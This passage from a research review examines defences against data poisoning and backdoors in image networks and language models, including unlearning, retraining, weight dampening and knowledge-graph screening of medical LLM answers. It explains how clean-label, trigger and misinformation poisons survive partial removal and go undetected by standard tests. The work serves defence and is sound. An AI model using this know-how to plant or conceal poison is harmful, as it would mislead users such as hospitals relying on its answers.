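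No method removed the effects of all the attacks. Continued training raised accuracy after the availability attack from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% of a network retrained without the poison. But it typically failed against gradient matching, even though the network's overall accuracy remained competitive. Gradient ascent reduced the success of gradient matching on the image network but did not help as much on GPT-2. After the availability attack, it left the image network at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

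The Gaussian attack shows how a model can seem to have forgotten data when it hasn't. Let $\xi$ be the noise added to a training image, $\epsilon$ its standard deviation and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean image. The test computes

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\|g\|}$$

If the network doesn't depend on the noise, $I$ averages zero over many images. In one example, the average had a magnitude of 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards, so about two-thirds of the trace remained. Most of the methods had appeared to work well on a standard test of whether an example was in the training data. The gradient-matching results matter more for repairing a model, because a stop sign that still gets the wrong label is a bigger problem than a harmless trace of noise.

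Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that poisoned examples move the weights further than clean ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. In a logistic regression on features from a trained network, removing poisoned examples did shift the model much more than removing the same kind of clean data.

The other explanation is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects. Let $v$ be the change that would undo the poisoning and $g_c$ the gradient on clean data. A training step of size $\alpha$ moves the weights towards the repaired model by

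$$-\alpha\,\frac{\langle g_c,v\rangle}{\|v\|}$$

which is close to zero if the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Pawelczyk and colleagues found this pattern in a linear regression. Deep networks may behave differently, but the explanation fits Guo and colleagues' finding that clean data alone left most of the attack intact, while inputs from the poisoned region removed it. Those inputs provide gradients in the direction that clean data lacks.

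Gradient ascent uses the poison to determine how to change the model's weights, which may be why it worked for Thota and Nilizadeh. Their poisoned summaries are wrong, so making the model less likely to write them is usually an improvement. A gradient-matching poison, however, can be a correctly labelled picture of a ship. Raising the loss on hundreds of these pictures pushes the network away from the target's false label, but it also trains the network to misclassify ships. The success of gradient ascent on summarisers is therefore little evidence that it can safely remove clean-label poison.

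Unlearning can also fail to fully repair a model poisoned with false labels. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tested unlearning methods on networks whose training data had labels swapped between pairs of classes. The methods reduced the damage, but none removed it completely. In *MUBox* (2025), one method maintained accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 known false labels but not with 5,000.

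### When some of the poison remains unknown

A defender can rarely identify every poisoned example. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer finds only a random share of the altered examples, from 10% to 100%. They tested a backdoor in 1% of the training images and an attack with no trigger, which swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs in CIFAR-10.

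Researchers usually judge unlearning methods against retraining without the known poison, but this standard is inadequate when the remaining data still contains poison. Against the backdoor, retraining did not help until the developer had found at least 80% of the altered images. The 100 or so left in the training set were enough for the network to relearn the trigger. Against the swapped labels, retraining worked steadily better as the developer found more of them.

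The steady improvement makes sense because correctly labelled cats compete with the mislabelled ones. At first, half the cats are labelled "dog". If the developer removes half of those, only a third of the remaining cats have the wrong label, and the true label has a clear majority. When the poison consists of aeroplanes in a traffic-sign dataset, there are no correctly labelled aeroplanes to compete with it. A developer who finds 800 of 1,000 aeroplanes labelled "speed limit" still has 200 in the training set, so retraining could easily restore the attack. With gradient matching, removing part of the poison may be enough, because only a few of its examples have much effect. Neither case was part of these experiments.

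One unlearning method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the poison. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the other data. On CIFAR-10, it also lowered accuracy on other images by about nine points. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, modified the method and reduced its average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%, again in tests with triggers.

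Dampening did nothing to undo the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights in the backdoored network had ratios as high as 800, while no weight in the network with swapped labels reached 200. A trigger concentrates the damage in a few weights that are easy to pick out, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many weights that the network also needs for other purposes. Dampening is therefore a poor choice for adversarial poisoning unless someone shows that the particular attack also concentrates its damage in a few weights.

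### The case for retraining

Retraining from scratch removes the direct effect of every example the developer leaves out. For small fine-tuned models, it can also be faster than unlearning, although the usual objection to it is that it takes too long. In Thota and Nilizadeh's tests, retraining took 18 minutes, while unlearning took 14 minutes plus 14 to estimate influence. A developer who retrains also has to find the poison first, so a fair comparison might be 32 minutes for retraining and 28 for unlearning. Retraining restored normal behaviour in every case, and unlearning did so in 85.3%. The retraining result is surprising if the developer removed only the examples that the pipeline detected, since some poison should have remained.

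For larger language models, estimating influence took about three hours and each round of unlearning then took eight minutes, while each retraining took several hours. Unlearning therefore has a clearer advantage for these models if the developer expects to do it more than once. The advantage is greater still if the poison entered during pretraining, which few organisations can afford to repeat.

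Someone who has fine-tuned a trusted base model can also return to the base model and fine-tune it again on data from a source that the attacker could not reach. This discards all the poison without anyone having to identify it, but it requires collecting new data. It doesn't help if the poison is in the base model.

### With outputs alone

A hospital that uses a language model over the internet cannot change the model's weights, but it can check answers before anyone acts on them. Alber and colleagues tested this approach in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced a small part of The Pile, a large public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make models trained on the text more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well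 as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital could not have detected the poisoning with those tests.

Their screening method uses a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A program extracts the medical claims from an answer, looks for each one in the graph, and flags the answer if the graph doesn't support a claim. The method caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. In ordinary use, where harmful answers are presumably rarer than in the test, the share of false alarms would be higher.

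Screening a model's answers against a knowledge graph does not depend on how an error entered the model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that plants false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without making the model worse at other biomedical tasks. The attack uses no poisoned training examples, so a defender has none to find or unlearn, but screening could still catch the false answers.

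The method works only for claims that the graph covers. It can reject a wrong dose if the graph records doses, but it cannot detect that an answer leaves out a warning, and it may flag a correct finding that is too recent to be in the graph. Many planted behaviours also involve no claim that can be checked. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala in a poem or consistently recommend one of two equally effective drugs, and neither behaviour would contradict any database.
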